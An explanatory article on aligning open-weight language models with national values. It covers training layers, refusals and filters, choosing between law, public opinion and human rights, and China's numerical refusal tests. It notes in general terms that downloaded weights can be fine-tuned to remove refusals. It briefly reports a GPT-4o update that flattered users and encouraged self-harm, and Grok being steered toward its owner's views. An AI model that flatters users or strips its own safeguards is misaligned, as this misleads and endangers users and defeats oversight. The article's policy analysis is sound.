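# Aligning AI models with national and cultural values when their weights are open

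## Background: how a model acquires national values and what open weights change

National alignment of AI models means making a language model's answers fit the laws, public values or official views of a particular country. Governments commission it, companies do it to serve foreign markets, and researchers do it for languages and cultures that the largest developers may not prioritise. Many of these projects start from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change, whatever its licence says. This gives a country control over its own copy, but other people can change their copies too, so a developer that builds national values into a model cannot be sure that every copy will keep them.

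### Four layers behind an answer

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that uses them to continue a text. The program handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Refusals usually arise the same way, because after certain requests the weights give a high probability to an opening such as "I'm sorry, but".

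Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a satirical poem about her country's head of state, and the chatbot declines. The refusal could come from either of two stages of training, which shape the model's weights, or from either of two controls that the company running the chatbot places around the weights.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs the model over a very large collection of documents and adjusts the weights to make each token that actually comes next more probable. The standard objective is to minimise cross-entropy, the average of −log *p* over the collection, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next (Lin, *Six misconceptions about large language models*, 2026). Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

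National values enter pretraining through the choice of documents. Developers already filter pages by counting forbidden words, blocking whole websites and running classifiers that score each page. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, point out that the same tools can remove a historical event or a political viewpoint. A government can also add material. They cite the "mainstream values corpus" that the *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party, developed for training models. If the collection held thousands of reverent articles about the head of state and no mockery, the model would have little to draw on for the satirical poem. It might instead write a poem of praise, or object that such verse insults the nation, because similar text in the documents continued that way. A model cannot produce what pretraining left out unless post-training or the conversation supplies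 it.

After pretraining, a model only continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant that answers questions and declines some of them. Developers can train it on requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they have people compare answers, train a second model to predict those preferences, and use its scores to train the first. Developers can also start from written principles. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model uses the principles to criticise and revise draft answers, and the results are used for further training. OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment trains a model to reason over written policies before it answers.

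Whoever selects the raters or writes the principles directly influences the model's values. Raters might mark down every poem that ridicules the leader, or the developer might add a few hundred requests for such poems to the training data, each paired with a polite refusal. The model then declines to write them, even though pretraining gave it the ability. Lin argues that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, and that the pretrained model already carries the norms and omissions of the people who wrote and collected its documents. For these reasons, Lin rejects the description of post-training as a filter over a neutral model.

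The third layer, run-time instructions, is ordinary text that the company places ahead of the user's message in every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. For the poem, the instruction could be a single line: "Users of this service are in country X. Decline requests to ridicule its head of state." Without that line, the same weights may write the poem. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public document on how its models should behave, ranks such instructions by authority. The highest are rules that nobody can override in a conversation, followed by OpenAI's own system messages, instructions from developers who build products on the model, and the user's requests. OpenAI can vary the system-level rules by product and by user characteristics such as age. Developers and users may not know that a system message exists.

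Service-side filters are separate programs that inspect what goes into the model and what comes out. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Spec covers the model, while monitoring, policy enforcement and other layers belong to the product around it. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes such filters acting at three points: the user's question, the web search that the chatbot runs to answer it, and the finished or half-finished reply. A filter on the question might match the leader's name with the word "satirical" and return a stock notice, so that the request never reaches the model. A filter on the reply might let six lines of the poem appear, detect a banned nickname in the seventh, and replace the whole text with an error message.

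A refusal trained into a model's weights can look identical to the user to one produced by a server-side filter, and telling them apart requires access to the weights. Lin gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that was trained to refuse some requests and whose official app adds server-side filters. Anyone with the equipment can run R1 without the app and see which refusals remain, which outsiders cannot do with a closed model.

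| Layer | Where it sits | What happens to it in a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | In the weights | Stays, though later training can add to it or alter it |
| Post-training | In the weights | Stays until someone trains or edits it away |
| Run-time instructions | In text placed before the conversation | Disappears unless the new operator supplies its own |
| Service-side filters | In separate software on the host's machines | Disappears unless the new operator installs its own |

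A developer can publish a recommended prompt or a companion filter alongside the weights. A cooperative operator may well use them, but no operator has to. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call external filters valuable to release but trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. A developer that wants every downloaded copy to refuse the poem therefore has to put the refusal in the weights, though someone can still remove it from their copy.

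### Releasing a model and changing it

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as open-weight when the public can download its parameters. People often call such models "open source", but most releases leave out the training data and training code, and some, such as Meta's Llama models, have restrictive licences. A licence limits what users may lawfully do with a model, but someone who ignores it can still run the model on their own machine.

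There are several degrees of access between a fully closed model and a fully open one. A company may offer only a chatbot, or an application programming interface (API) that lets other firms' software send requests to the model. It may also let customers fine-tune the model through the API. Fine-tuning of this kind matters for national projects because the customer can change the model's behaviour without holding the weights, and the company can still withdraw the model.

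Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. The original developer does it during post-training, and anyone with a copy of the weights can do it afterwards. A ministry could fine-tune a model on its country's statutes and on questions that citizens ask about them. A hobbyist could then train the ministry's version on a few thousand satirical verses to remove its tendency to refuse to write them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists ways other than training to change a model without the developer's cooperation or knowledge, such as combining its weights with those of another model or quantizing them. Quantizing means storing each number less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Some groups also edit selected weights directly.

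A derivative model is made by modifying another model's weights, and it can be modified in turn. A company in one country might publish a model, a university in a second might improve its command of the local language, and a firm in a third might shrink it and remove its refusals. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often go through many such stages, frequently across jurisdictions, while the development of closed models tends to stay centralised. The person who eventually uses the model may know nothing about the first company, but that company's choice of training documents still shapes the answers.

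Distillation, by contrast, copies a model's behaviour without changing that model's weights. A developer collects answers from one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to imitate them. The developer needs only the teacher's outputs, so even a closed model can serve as a teacher. Developers often combine the two methods. If a laboratory downloads model A and fine-tunes it on answers collected from model B, the resulting model is a derivative of A and a student of B. A habit of praising or criticising a government could then come from either A or B.

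### Three meanings of "national values"

The word "alignment" does not specify whose values count. Bengio and colleagues define it as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. "National values" is also ambiguous, since it can mean what a country's law requires, what its people believe, or what its government would like said.

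A hypothetical country's constitution protects political satire. In surveys, seven in ten adults say mocking any president, in office or retired, is disrespectful, and they want chatbots to refrain. The government wants chatbots to decline satire of the sitting president but readily write it about his predecessor. Two users ask for satirical poems, one about each man. A model that follows the law may write both, one that follows public opinion declines both, and one that follows the government's line writes only the poem about the predecessor. Each model could reasonably be called "aligned with national values", and people disagree over which best fits that description.

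Most countries are less clear-cut than this example. A law can require providers to follow the government's line, as Ball and Hackemann describe in China, where a 2023 regulation requires AI-generated content to align with "socialist core values". The law and the government's line then largely coincide, but public opinion still has to be measured separately. Opinion also divides by region, age and religion, so a national average may describe few actual citizens. The choice of target standard, meaning the thing a project aligns its model to, determines what evidence could show success, because a high score against one standard is not evidence of alignment with the other two. Statutes and court rulings establish what the law permits, and official statements give the government's line. For public values, researchers use surveys, above all the World Values Survey, which repeats a common set of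 questions across many countries.

Developers do not always distinguish the three, though some separate at least two. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), on the company's approach to adapting ChatGPT for individual countries, names respecting local laws and reflecting cultural norms and values as separate aims.

### A hosted service and a released file

A company that hosts a model keeps the weights on machines it controls, so it can apply an instruction or filter in one country but not another, and change either overnight. OpenAI takes this approach, with one global model and local versions of the service, beginning with a pilot for students in Estonia. It promises that localization may affect language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. It also promises that where a law requires ChatGPT to omit something, each response will tell the user what type of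 information is missing and why. Only a company that controls the output can keep that promise, because a developer that releases weights can train the model to add the same notices but cannot stop other people from removing them in the copies they run.

In a two-country version of the poem example, country A forbids ridicule of its head of state and country B protects it. A host can add an instruction for users in A only, and delete that one line of text if a court in A strikes down the ban. A developer that releases weights has to decide before release whether to train the refusal in. If it does, users in B face a restriction that their own law does not impose. If it doesn't, the model will write the poem for users in A. The developer could train the model to answer differently by language or by a location stated in the conversation, but the weights contain no reliable sign of where they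 are running, and a user can state any location.

The developer also cannot take the file back. Tse and colleagues observe that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not reverse the release of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in this way. Websites such as Hugging Face can delete a model's file and make it harder to find, but copies remain on private machines. Bengio and colleagues add that a developer cannot guarantee that users of those copies will adopt a corrected version. Likewise, if a legislature changes the law and makes a refusal obsolete, that refusal stays in every copy whose owner does not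 remove it.

The freedom to alter the weights is also why many countries want them. The benefits Tse and colleagues list include easier adaptation to regional contexts and to languages with little training text, and the ability to keep sensitive data on local premises. They also caution that not just anyone can run or fine-tune the largest open-weight models, because doing so takes substantial computing power and expertise. Smaller models require much less.

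The same model can be both a hosted service and a downloadable file, as DeepSeek-R1 is. A ministry that downloads R1, fine-tunes it and offers it to citizens through a government website becomes a host. It can write its own instructions, install its own filters and change both whenever the law changes. But it controls only its own service. Citizens who prefer the original can download it instead, and if the ministry publishes its version, other people can change that too.

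## Choosing the standard: law, public opinion, government line or human rights

A ministry that downloads a model and offers its own version to citizens has to decide whether to align that version to the law, public opinion, the government's position or human rights treaties. Suppose a citizen asks the ministry's chatbot, "Should same-sex couples be allowed to marry?" In this hypothetical country, 60 percent of adults say no and 40 percent yes. The law does not recognise such marriages, but it lets people campaign for them. The government wants the chatbot to say only that marriage is between a man and a woman. The country has also ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that protects freedom of expression.

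### Law, public opinion and the official line

Local law is the simplest standard to justify. Legislatures and courts make it through known procedures, citizens can read it, and people who think a rule is wrong can often challenge it. A foreign company has no obvious authority to ignore a country's law just because it prefers its own values. Principle 23 of the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights also starts from the position that businesses should comply with all applicable laws wherever they operate.

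But speech law mostly sets limits on what can be said. In the example, the chatbot stays within the law whether it argues for same-sex marriage, argues against it or declines to answer, so the ministry needs another standard to choose among them. Laws also vary by country, and Ball and Hackemann warn that providers may apply the strictest country's rules to all users to save the cost of tuning a model for each region. A developer that releases one set of weights worldwide has even more reason to do this.

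One argument for using public opinion as the standard is that a model should serve the people who use it. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, argue that a model trained so heavily towards one outlook that it cannot express others is of little use to people who do not share that outlook. They cite evidence that many models lean towards male, White, American, liberal and wealthy views. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) refers to a "Silicon Valley default". If a model has to lean some way, the people who live with its answers have a better claim to decide than the engineers who trained it. But public opinion is hard to translate into model behaviour. If 60 per cent of people answer no to a question and 40 per cent answer yes, the chatbot could always say no, say no six times in ten, or explain both views.

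The best argument for the government's line is that voters chose the government and can remove it, whereas they never chose the company. Governments already state official positions through embassies, school curricula and health campaigns, and a citizen who asks a ministry's chatbot about a disputed border may reasonably expect the ministry's position. The argument seems right for official speech that is labelled as such. It is much weaker for a general-purpose assistant that presents the official position as neutral fact or hides the alternatives, and it has little force where voters cannot remove the government.

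### Human rights as a floor

Unlike the other candidates, human rights law leaves most questions open and sets a minimum that law, public opinion and government policy may not go below. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to hold opinions, without exception, and the right to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds". The right to receive information matters most here because the person asking a chatbot a question has it whether or not the chatbot's output counts as anyone's expression.

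That right has limits. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011), written by the expert body that monitors the Covenant, explains the test that a restriction has to pass:

1. A law must provide for it, in terms precise enough for people to adjust their conduct.
2. It must serve one of the aims the Covenant lists: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
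3. It must be necessary and proportionate. The state has to use the least intrusive measure that would work, and show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat.

The UN Human Rights Committee applies this strictly. Heads of state are open to criticism, and an insult to a public figure does not by itself justify a penalty. A state may not ban a website solely for criticising the government. Blasphemy laws are incompatible with the Covenant unless they target the incitement to hatred that Article 20 obliges states to prohibit. The Committee also rejects laws that penalise opinions about historical facts, though several European democracies have such laws.

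Article 19 bears on whether citizens may hear the arguments about same-sex marriage, but it does not settle whether the country should legalise it. If the government passed a law ordering chatbots to withhold the arguments in favour, it would probably cite public morals. The Committee requires such limits to rest on principles "not deriving exclusively from a single tradition" and to respect non-discrimination, so a ban based only on the majority's religious teaching would fail.

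The Covenant binds only states that have joined it. Open Society Justice Initiative's *UN Human Rights Committee* (2011) put the number at more than 165, but China, which signed in 1998, has never ratified it. The Guiding Principles reach further because they apply to companies everywhere, but as an expectation, not a treaty obligation. Under Principle 23, a company that local law prevents from fully respecting human rights should still respect them "to the greatest extent possible in the circumstances" and be able to demonstrate its efforts. BIICL, a British legal research institute, lists the options: complying in another way, challenging the law in court, delaying compliance, "responsible non-compliance" and leaving the country. A chatbot company that has to withhold something could at least tell the user so, as OpenAI has promised to do.

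Under Principle 19, a company's duties depend on its part in the harm. A company that causes a harm should stop. One that contributes to a harm should stop contributing and use its leverage (its ability to change the wrongdoer's conduct) to reduce any remaining harm. A company connected to a harm only because a business partner uses its product to cause it should use whatever leverage it has, try to gain more, and consider ending the relationship if that fails.

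A developer that trains a state's unlawful restrictions into its model has plausibly caused or contributed to the resulting harm. Responsibility is less clear when a developer publishes an ordinary model and a ministry later modifies it to censor content. The developer may have no business relationship with the ministry, and it cannot end the ministry's access by withdrawing the weights, so most of its leverage comes before release.

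### One question under three kinds of pluralism

None of these standards fully settles how the chatbot should answer when the public is divided. Sorensen and colleagues define three ways for a model to be pluralistic, and each leads to a different answer to the citizen's question about marriage.

**Overton pluralism** means giving the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths" of the population would agree with it. The chatbot would set out the cases for and against same-sex marriage, and perhaps civil unions as a middle position.

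Someone has to decide which answers belong in the window. Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling people for answers, grouping similar ones, and dropping those that fall below a minimum level of support or fail another test, such as safety. If the ministry set the minimum at 5 percent, the view that same-sex couples should be jailed would drop out with 4 percent support but stay in with 15 percent, unless the ministry also had a rule that does not depend on popularity, which the human rights floor could supply. A badly drawn window also creates false balance by giving a fringe claim the same standing as a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues propose stating how much support or certainty each answer has, which here would mean telling the citizen about the 60–40 split.

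**Steerable pluralism** means answering faithfully from a perspective that someone has specified. A student could ask for the best case a conservative Catholic would make, then for a secular liberal's reply, and get a good version of both. The answers may not be faithful, though, because a model can respond to a demographic label with stereotypes, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. "Answer as a citizen of this country" is a poor instruction for the marriage question because citizens disagree, and a model that always says no presents the view of 60 percent as everyone's. Steering gives users access to more views if they choose the perspective, but if the ministry fixes it in the run-time instructions, every user gets the government's line.

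**Distributional pluralism** means that the model gives each answer as often as the population does. Wu and Bodhwani write this as *P*ₘ(*y* | *x*, *g*) ≈ *P*ₕ(*y* | *x*, *g*), so the probability that the model gives answer *y* to question *x* should be close to the share of people in group *g* who give it. If users asked the chatbot the marriage question 1,000 times, it would say no about 600 times and yes about 400.

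One measure of the error is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the chatbot's shares of answers and the population's. If 60% of people say no and 40% say yes, a chatbot that always says no scores (|1 − 0.6| + |0 − 0.4|) / 2 = 0.4. One that flips a coin scores 0.1, so by this measure it represents the population better than one that always repeats the majority view.

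Matching the distribution of public opinion is useful for simulating a population or piloting a survey. It works badly for advice, because each citizen gets one opinion chosen at random and may never learn that there are others. It also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity. For a public chatbot, presenting the range of reasonable answers looks like the better default, and users can then steer the model toward particular views.

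Researchers have mostly worked on steering and distribution matching. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found 29 that stated both a pluralistic aim and a measured human population. Of these 29, seven tested steering by country or region and ten tested distribution matching, but none tested whether a model covered the range of views held in a particular country. A developer who wants to claim such coverage for Indonesia or Egypt has few methods to copy.

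Training can also favour one kind of pluralism over another. Sorensen and colleagues compared several older models before and after post-training. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from Japanese survey answers rose from 0.33 to 0.51, on a scale where zero means identical. Lake and colleagues (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, reply that post-training mostly removes unhelpful answers and gathers several views into one longer response, so the weaker match with surveys partly reflects a wider range of views in each response. The two findings are compatible. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, a University of Washington thesis, finds that current instruction training also makes models harder to steer, but it presents a training method that improves both instruction-following and several kinds of pluralism. The losses therefore seem to come from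 particular methods and not to be inevitable in post-training.

### Whether a country is the right unit

The discussion so far has treated the country as the group whose views count. The objection is that a national average may describe few actual citizens. Wu and Bodhwani use a made-up case to show how badly a national figure can mislead, and the example below applies the same structure to the marriage question. Each age group makes up half the population, and the chatbot has been told to answer as a member of each.

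| Age group | People who say no | Chatbot answers that say no |
|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 30% | 90% |
| 45 and over | 90% | 30% |
| Whole country | 60% | 60% |

The chatbot matches the country perfectly and gets both generations backwards.

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, tested how much the country label matters. They used the European Social Survey of 2023–24, which covers 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They asked ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek the survey's questions on values and opinions, 20 times each and in English, and took each model's most common answer. They then scored each respondent from 0 to 1 on how closely his or her answers agreed with a model's.

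The results support the objection. Richer and better-educated people agreed more with the models. The widest gap within any social factor was in religion, where Muslim and Eastern Orthodox respondents scored about 0.051 below Protestants. But the gap between the highest-scoring country, Sweden, and the lowest, Bulgaria, was 0.0896. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples so that every country had a similar social make-up, the differences between countries barely shrank. Depending on the model, country alone explained 7.3 to 27.8 percent of the variation in individual scores, at least on par with all 15 social factors combined.

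Those figures are for the full set of questions, which includes climate change, European unification and adoption by same-sex couples. On a narrower set of 21 questions about basic personal values, country explained much less for most of the models. Country is therefore likely to predict someone's view on a policy dispute such as same-sex marriage better than it predicts how much they value security or independence. Even together, country and social factors left more than half of the variation unexplained. The study measures how much people agree with models rather than with each other, so it is only indirect evidence of how widely people in a country share values.

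Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, make the strongest case for keeping a unit roughly the size of a country. They argue that many judgments depend on shared expectations, such as what children owe their parents, which neither a universal standard nor one person's preferences can supply. They recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, screening them for sustained ties to the culture. Replacing these participants with people from another culture changed the estimated values, but so did narrowing the sample to particular subgroups. A national project therefore needs a varied group of people from the country.

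Yao and colleagues also found that people's answers to abstract questionnaires only weakly predicted what they prioritized in concrete situations. For example, a survey can show that 60 percent of people oppose same-sex marriage, but not how those people would want a chatbot to answer a father whose son has just come out to him.

### Minorities and the charge of cultural bias

Following majority opinion can be unfair to a minority even when the opinion is measured accurately. Suppose people rate a chatbot's possible answers to a yes-or-no question on a scale from 0 to 1. Sixty percent give a flat "no" a 1, and the other 40 percent give it 0.1. Everyone gives 0.6 to an answer that explains both sides. The flat "no" averages 0.64 and the other answer 0.60, so a developer who trains the chatbot on average ratings will get the flat "no".

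Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas that make this choice explicit. The score of an answer is (mean of *u*^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)), where *u* is each person's rating and α sets how much weight the least satisfied receive. At α = 0 this is the plain average. At α = 1 it is the geometric mean, and the flat "no" falls to about 0.40 while the two-sided answer stays at 0.60. As α grows without limit, only the least satisfied person counts, and the scores approach 0.1 and 0.6. A moderate concern for the minority is therefore enough to reverse the result. The formula does not determine what α should be, and using it requires assuming that one person's 0.6 means the same as another's.

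The majority can object that a developer who overrides a view held by 60 percent of a country puts the judgment of a few employees in place of the judgment of millions. This is a serious objection to a model that refuses to voice the majority's view or treats it as beneath discussion. It does not apply to the human rights floor, which lets the majority state its case in full and only stops it from silencing everyone else.

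Refusing to answer does not solve the problem, because a refusal gives neither side's view. Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues (2024) built *CIVICS*, a dataset of 699 statements on LGBTQI rights, social welfare, immigration, disability rights and surrogacy. The statements came from governments, civil rights groups, news agencies and similar bodies, in five languages and nine national contexts. When the researchers asked five open-weight chat models whether each statement was true, they counted 351 refusals. LGBTQI rights drew the most refusals, 110, but the topic also had many statements, and immigration drew about as many refusals per statement. Refusals varied far more by model. Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 257 of them and Cohere's Command-R for 8. These are 2024 models, but a ministry that picked one of them would also have got its pattern of refusals.

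*CIVICS* also illustrates the charge that a universal standard is really one culture's standard. Pistilli and colleagues based their value labels on international human rights documents, and all five people who applied the labels were White and based in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, argues that benchmarks help to create what they appear to measure, and can entrench one narrow perspective and push others aside. The legal standard faces a similar complaint. The Human Rights Committee refuses to allow governments a "margin of appreciation", or room for national discretion, in judging restrictions on expression, so the moral judgment of a devout society that sees blasphemy as a grave injury counts for little.

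One good reply to the charge is that governments from many traditions accepted these texts. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles unanimously in June 2011, according to Privacy International's *United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*. That carries some weight, though diplomats' votes are not evidence of what their populations believe. The better reply is that the floor requires very little. It does not require the chatbot to favour same-sex marriage, or any other conclusion. The rule against basing moral limits on a single tradition applies to a Western secular tradition as much as to a religious one, although the Committee does not explain how many traditions would be enough. The charge is harder to answer when developers treat "human rights" as a full set of preferred opinions rather than a limit on suppression.

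### The same methods in a censor's hands

Whichever standard the ministry picks, the training methods are much the same. Ball and Hackemann argue that alignment methods are "purpose-agnostic" because the training that makes a model withhold bomb-making instructions can also make it withhold information about a massacre or an opposition party's platform. They write that China's internet regulator reportedly requires providers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Private owners can also control what their models say. After Elon Musk publicly objected to answers from his company's model Grok, apparent changes to its system prompt moved it towards his views, and some of the updates also led it to praise Hitler.

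Ball and Hackemann argue that alignment research should continue because unaligned models can help criminals and have been linked to suicides. Libertarians might disagree, since adults can decide for themselves what to read and nobody asks Microsoft to inspect every document written in Word. Ball and Hackemann also consider the objection that the danger is overstated because governments can already ban models outright and courts in liberal democracies can restrain abuse. But a slanted answer may be harder to notice than a ban, and courts offer little protection where the state is the censor.

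If the method is neutral, only the target can distinguish alignment from censorship. Ball and Hackemann accept that societies disagree about the limits of free speech, and they reserve "misuse" for two clear cases: alignment that violates internationally recognised human rights, and alignment that serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or contest it. The first case relies on the human rights floor, so anyone who dismisses that floor as Western needs another way to tell safeguards from censorship. Under their definition, a ministry could train its chatbot on local law, customs and the country's actual range of opinion without committing misuse. Training it to conceal the case for same-sex marriage would be misuse, even if 60 percent of the public supported doing so.

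The proposed remedies for censorship are independent audits, tests for suppressed information that work without the provider's cooperation, public education and competition between models. Open weights help with the audits and the competition, but they also let a government that could never have trained a capable model turn an existing one into a censored model at low cost.

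## What national rules require of AI speech

A ministry or company that wants a model to follow local law has to find out what the law requires of a chatbot, who is legally responsible for a breach, and how compliance would be checked. Of the jurisdictions below, only China sets a numerical test for what a model writes. Elsewhere, prosecutors and regulators mostly apply laws written for speakers, publishers and websites, and it is often unclear which category a chatbot's owner falls into.

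### China: a duty with pass marks

The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023. Article 4 has five parts. The first requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and bars content that incites subversion of state power, harms the national image, undermines national unity, promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity, or spreads false and harmful information. The other four cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, other people's rights (such as reputation and privacy), and the accuracy and reliability of answers.

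The duty applies to anyone who offers a generative service to the public in mainland China, including through an API. The Measures do not cover firms that use a model only internally. A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a safety assessment and file with the regulator.

Article 4 contains nothing an engineer can measure. The national standards committee SAC/TC260 supplied the measurements in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then issued a national standard based on it, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025 and in force since 1 November 2025. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, which are subject to the standard's test, helped draft it.

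Both texts list 31 risks in five groups that follow the five parts of Article 4: eight violations of core socialist values, nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations, seven violations of other people's rights, and two kinds of unreliable answer in sensitive services such as medicine. Under the 2025 standard, a provider works through these steps:

1. **Vet the sources of training data.** The provider samples each website or dataset before collecting from it, and again afterwards. If more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", the provider may not use that source.
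2. **Filter the data and check the result.** Staff review at least 4,000 random items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, with a pass mark of 98 percent.
3. **Build a keyword library.** It needs at least 10,000 terms and weekly updates, with at least 200 terms for each core-values risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination.
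4. **Test for risky answers.** The provider writes at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, with no fewer than 50 on each core-values or discrimination risk and 20 on each of the others. People judge the answers to at least 1,000 of them, and software judges the answers to at least 1,000. In both tests, at least 90 percent of answers must be free of every listed risk.
5. **Test refusals in both directions.** The provider writes at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and at least 500 that it must answer, then draws at least 300 from each bank. The model has to refuse at least 95 percent of the first sample and no more than 5 percent of the second.
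6. **Repeat.** The provider updates the banks of risky and must-refuse questions at least monthly, and reassesses the service after important changes to the model.

With samples of 300, the model must refuse at least 285 of the forbidden questions and no more than 15 of the permitted ones. A model that would refuse 93 percent of all forbidden questions falls short of the standard but would pass on about one random sample in ten. The difficulty of the questions, which the provider writes, affects the result more than chance in sampling does. Regulators may expect more in practice than the written rules require. Ball and Hackemann describe 5,000 to 10,000 forbidden prompts, which is ten to twenty times the written minimum.

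The bank of questions that a model must answer covers China's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A provider therefore cannot pass by training its model to refuse everything political. The model has to answer questions about Chinese politics and history without harming the national image. Neither text mentions Tiananmen, so each provider has to decide whether June 1989 is history that its model must discuss or content that it must withhold, and a cautious provider will choose to withhold it.

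Both texts define "model-generated content" as what the model directly produces, before any other processing. The 90 percent test therefore applies before a service-side filter changes the answer, and a provider should not be able to pass it with a filter alone. The 2025 standard also moved the duty to refuse from its rules on running a service to its rules on model output. Both choices push providers to build restrictions into the weights, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets them too.

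Clause 6(a) of the 2024 text required a provider that built its service on someone else's foundation model to choose one that the developer had filed with the regulator. Read literally, this excluded foreign open-weight models that had not been filed. The 2025 standard has no such clause. It only recommends that providers disclose which foundation model they use, and assessors treat disclosure as optional. A service built on a foreign model still has to pass every test, and the Interim Measures still require filing.

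The 2025 standard also dropped a ban on training with information that China blocks online and an instruction to guide models towards "positive" content. It added rules for models that run on a user's own device. The provider must install a keyword filter on the device and update it when the device is online.

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, and the lists of risks and tests are in appendices labelled "for reference". But the standard is partly meant to support the filing process, so a company that needs to file has good reason to treat the numbers as binding. The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology consider it unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and update models so often. Passing the tests also does not fully protect a company. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements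 for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which discusses an earlier draft, notes that the list of risks omits some prohibitions in China's general rules on online content.

Those general rules also cover what the state would like people to hear. Ge Chen wrote the China chapter of *That Violates My Policies*, a report led by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) for The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. Chen describes a shift from suppressing content to promoting it. Rules from 2019 encourage people who produce online content to spread Xi Jinping Thought and the Communist Party's policies, and require platforms to display such material prominently. He cites DeepSeek's answers on Taiwan and Xinjiang as an example of the same approach in a chatbot. However, the rules only encourage producers to spread this material, and the model standard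 does not test for enthusiasm, so a chatbot that describes the political system accurately and blandly could pass.

### Germany, France and the European Union

Section 130 of Germany's Criminal Code punishes anyone who publicly, or at a meeting, approves of, denies or plays down the Nazi genocide in a way that could disturb the public peace. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. A 2008 EU decision requires member states to punish Holocaust denial at least where it is likely to incite violence or hatred, but each state defines its own offence.

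Germany's offence of Holocaust denial is hard to apply to a chatbot. It covers a person who makes a public statement, and an answer shown privately to one user may not be public. If the user then posts the answer, the user is the obvious defendant. Prosecuting the developer would be harder, because someone must have intended the denial, and no employee wrote or read the sentence. The law also exempts teaching, research, art and reporting. It is legal for a model to explain what deniers claim and why they are wrong, so refusing to discuss the Holocaust at all goes further than German law requires.

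The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, treats content as illegal if it breaks EU law or the law of a member state, and adds no list of forbidden opinions. Companies that host users' content must act when someone notifies them of illegal material. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess "systemic risks" every year, including the spread of illegal content and harm to elections or fundamental rights, and take steps to reduce them. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. The platforms assess themselves, outside auditors check their work, and the Commission can investigate. Unlike China, the EU sets no question bank or refusal rate.

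EU lawmakers wrote the Digital Services Act (DSA) with users' posts in mind, so a stand-alone chatbot that writes its own text is hard to classify. A chatbot inside a social network is easier to bring under the law. The leading case involves Grok, which Musk's company xAI offers through his social network X. Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports assesses Grok. She argues that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed them all.

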